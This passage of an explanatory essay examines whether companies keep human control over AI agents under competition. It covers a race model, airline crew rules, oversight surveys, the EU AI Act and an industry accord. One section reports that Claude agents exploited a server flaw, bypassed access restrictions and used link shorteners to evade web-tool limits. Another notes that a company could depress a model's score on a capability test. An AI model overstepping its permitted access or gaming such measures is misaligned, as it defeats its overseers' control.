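| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes every race in the table safer. The races are more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader 0.2 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would gain by cutting safety to overtake it.

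Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but it can make disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability. In that case, with *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

If *s* stands for the amount of human control a company keeps, the model describes a rush to release a decisive product fairly well, but it fits most of the cases in earlier sections poorly. Robotaxi companies and trading firms compete every day, so they can see a rival's failure and change course. In the model, cutting safety always moves a team ahead, whereas people made many of the robot arms more successful. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested that developers may need some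 safety to make a product work. The discussion also included a suggestion to add a government regulator to the model.

The model also assumes that teams suffer from any disaster they cause. A company that could leave most of the harm to others would have more reason to take risks, so the model understates this danger.

The finding about information concerns what teams know about one another's capability. The model doesn't cover what happens if they can check one another's precautions, so the finding isn't an argument against audits. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and suggest that teams could agree to take fewer risks than they would choose separately. Such an agreement would be hard to keep if nobody could check the precautions.

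### Airlines and the second pilot

Airlines have a strong reason to reduce human control, because pilots are expensive and autopilots already do most of the flying in cruise. Long flights often carry an extra pilot so that two can stay on duty while another rests. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot supervises the cruise alone while the other sleeps. According to a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), they see this as a possible step toward flying large airliners with a single pilot from takeoff to landing.

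EASA's study of single-pilot operations concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, equal safety between one-pilot and two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (AIN, *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research*, 2025). The study found that current technology could not adequately reduce several risks, including a lone pilot falling ill, tiring or becoming drowsy, and having nobody to cross-check their actions (AFM, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025).

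EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot. It did not show that flying with one pilot would cause more accidents, and it left open the possibility of new cockpits that could monitor a pilot's health and workload. But equal safety is hard to prove when accidents are rare. If two-pilot crews had one fatal accident in 5 million flights, regulators would need about 15 million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident to be 95 percent confident that flying with one pilot was no worse. No airline could collect that evidence before getting permission, so EASA has to rely on simulators and engineering analysis.

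Commercial pressure has not settled so far whether airlines can fly with fewer pilots. Aviation A2Z's *EASA halts single pilot ops research amid safety and tech gaps* (2025) describes a push from manufacturers such as Airbus and strong opposition from pilots' unions, whose members have jobs as well as safety at stake. Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that EASA had already moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. Since European airlines all have to wait, none loses ground to European rivals by doing so.

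However, airlines dropped navigators and flight engineers once instruments and computers could do their work. Aviation rules have slowed the removal of people and made it depend on evidence, but have not prevented it.

### What companies do with AI agents

Most companies don't have to prove to a regulator that an AI agent is safe before they stop reviewing its work, but many still review it. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, which asked 140 of its readers and panel members about agents that change live software. Thirty-five percent said their organizations ruled out changes without human review for the foreseeable future. Another 27 percent already allowed unreviewed changes by some low-risk agents, and 20 percent were working toward allowing them within a year. Most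 of the rest did not use autonomous agents.

Among organizations that used such agents, the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20 percent in July to 42 percent in August. Companies seldom change policy that fast, and each survey drew a separate group of volunteers, so some of the rise may reflect differences in who answered. Yet Plumb found a similar shift among people with the final say over AI purchases. The share whose organizations allowed or planned to allow unreviewed changes fell from 88 to 61 percent.

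The companies have good reason to be cautious even if they care only about their own losses. Of those that test agents before using them, 61 percent had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. The company itself bears much of the harm from such a failure. The survey doesn't show that these failures caused the change in policy.

*Measuring Agents in Production* surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams about agents in actual use. It found that successful teams relied on simple workflows and heavy human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*.

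Other figures seem to show the opposite. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77 percent of companies' use of Claude through Anthropic's developer interface followed automation patterns, in which companies often handed over a whole task. The data covers only the traffic between the companies and the model, so it can't show whether somebody checked the result afterward.

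The headline figure in Zapier's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026) lumps together executives who reserve human oversight for high-stakes work and those who have no human oversight. The first group may be using its reviewers well, since people who check everything tend to miss more. Zapier sells automation software, and VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part, so neither survey gives a reliable figure for companies in general.

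Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, while only two had eliminated jobs entirely and laid people off. The remaining staff have more output to check, though having fewer staff does not necessarily mean less human control.

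Some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors develop the judgment they used to gain by writing drafts and will need as future reviewers. Joint review takes more of the lawyers' time per draft than review by one lawyer.

The interviews also show that managers may not know how much control they have given up. One executive found that employees were reluctant to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Their employer may believe that a person is doing work that an agent does with little checking. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions. Huxiu doesn't report how many similar errors went unnoticed.

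### A developer that gave up live internet access

In October 2026 Anthropic restricted its agents after they acted on real websites in unintended ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web tool. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

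Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Like the hard limits on a broker's orders, this limit is set in advance and applies whether or not anyone is watching the agent. But Anthropic gave up some of its ability to test and improve its product, because many customers want agents that can use the web, and a test on saved or simulated pages probably reveals less about how an agent will behave on live ones.

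Even so, the suspension is only modest evidence that competitors will accept losses, because it applied to testing rather than to the product Anthropic sells. Customers therefore had no immediate reason to switch. Another incident on a government site could also have damaged Anthropic's standing with regulators and customers, so the company had reasons beyond preventing direct harm to suspend testing.

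Outsiders also have few ways to check whether the company keeps to the suspension. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved and limited the details it gave of each case, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### Attempts at common rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or medical devices. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The law requires approval control only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

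The duty also applies to foreign companies that sell such systems in the EU, so a company's rivals could not legally ignore it in that market. But it does not cover military systems, and most coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories.

Companies have not yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready, and presented the wider package as a way to make European companies more competitive.

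Once the duty applies, a company could evade it by classifying a system as low-risk or by appointing an overseer who approves everything. Regulators can demand documents and logs. They could catch an overseer who approved something every two seconds, but approvals a minute apart would not prove that the overseer had read what they approved.

The less often regulators catch violators, the larger the fines would have to be. In the break-even example, the company that bears a quarter of the loss gains a net 10 units by dropping control. If regulators caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed 100 units to change the company's decision.

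The White House Accord on Super Intelligence binds companies much more loosely. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Basu describes a one-page pact with four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent supervision by the company's board. Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

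These commitments concern how the companies govern themselves. As Basu describes them, they don't require a person to approve or watch an agent's actions, so a company could honor the accord and still give its agents full autonomy. It could also hire a lenient auditor. The accord doesn't cover companies that did not sign it.

A strict auditor could discover that a company had skipped a control, but the public would find out only if the auditor or the company published the finding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation.

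Some leaders of AI companies have called for a different kind of restraint. Plumb notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 urging slower development of the most advanced AI and stricter oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later backed greater caution. These statements aren't binding, but companies could turn them into a rule by agreeing not to build models above a certain level of capability until people can supervise them reliably. This would address the premise that the performance lost to human control grows as machines improve.

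The companies would first have to agree on how to measure capability. If the limit relied on a single test, a company could hold down its model's score on that test while improving the model at other tasks. The company would then technically comply, even though its agents were much more capable than the limit was meant to allow.

Enforcing such a limit would also require companies to reveal their capabilities to one another or to an inspector. In the race model, this information increases the danger if the agreement collapses, because every company knows how close its rivals are.

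### Whether restraint can survive rivalry

One argument that these restraints will fail is that the gain from dropping control is growing. If faster machines raised that gain in the break-even example from 20 units to 200, even a company that bears the whole 40 units of added expected loss would drop control. Governments could raise fines, but a company can satisfy many oversight rules by keeping a person who clicks "approve", and no court can impose the rules on a rival country's army. The EU postponed its oversight duty before it first applied. OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more independent on the day the White House accord was signed. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

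Part of this argument assumes that the gain grows while the danger stays the same, but a more capable agent can also do more damage before anyone stops it. If the gain and the added expected loss both rise tenfold, with the loss going from 40 to 400 units, a company that bears all of the loss still keeps control. A company that bears a quarter of it still drops control, even though the expected harm to other people is ten times as large.

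The best evidence that competitors can sustain restraint comes from aviation. European airlines all face the same crew rules, manufacturers need permission before airlines can use a new cockpit, and an inspector can count the pilots, so no airline has to trust a competitor's promise. The calls for restraint from the heads of AI companies also make sense in the two-company example, where both companies would rather be bound by the same rule than compete and both drop control.

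Cheaper control would make any such rule easier to follow. Suppose supervisory control cost companies A and B 2 units instead of 20 and prevented the same losses, and the business at stake shrank in proportion, from 25 units to 2.5. A company that alone dropped control would gain 4.5 units and add 40 units of expected loss. It would keep control if it bore more than about 11 percent of that loss. At the original cost of 20 units, it would drop control even if it bore all of the loss.

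AI agents lack two of the conditions that make the airline rule work. In the United States, developers can release a model without a regulator's approval, and nobody can tell whether a company's agents have competent human overseers by counting people in a room. Congress could require approval by law. To test the overseers, inspectors could send them harmful actions to review, just as known errors can be planted among a machine's answers. If an overseer approved one, inspectors would have evidence of poor oversight that a log of approvals could not provide.
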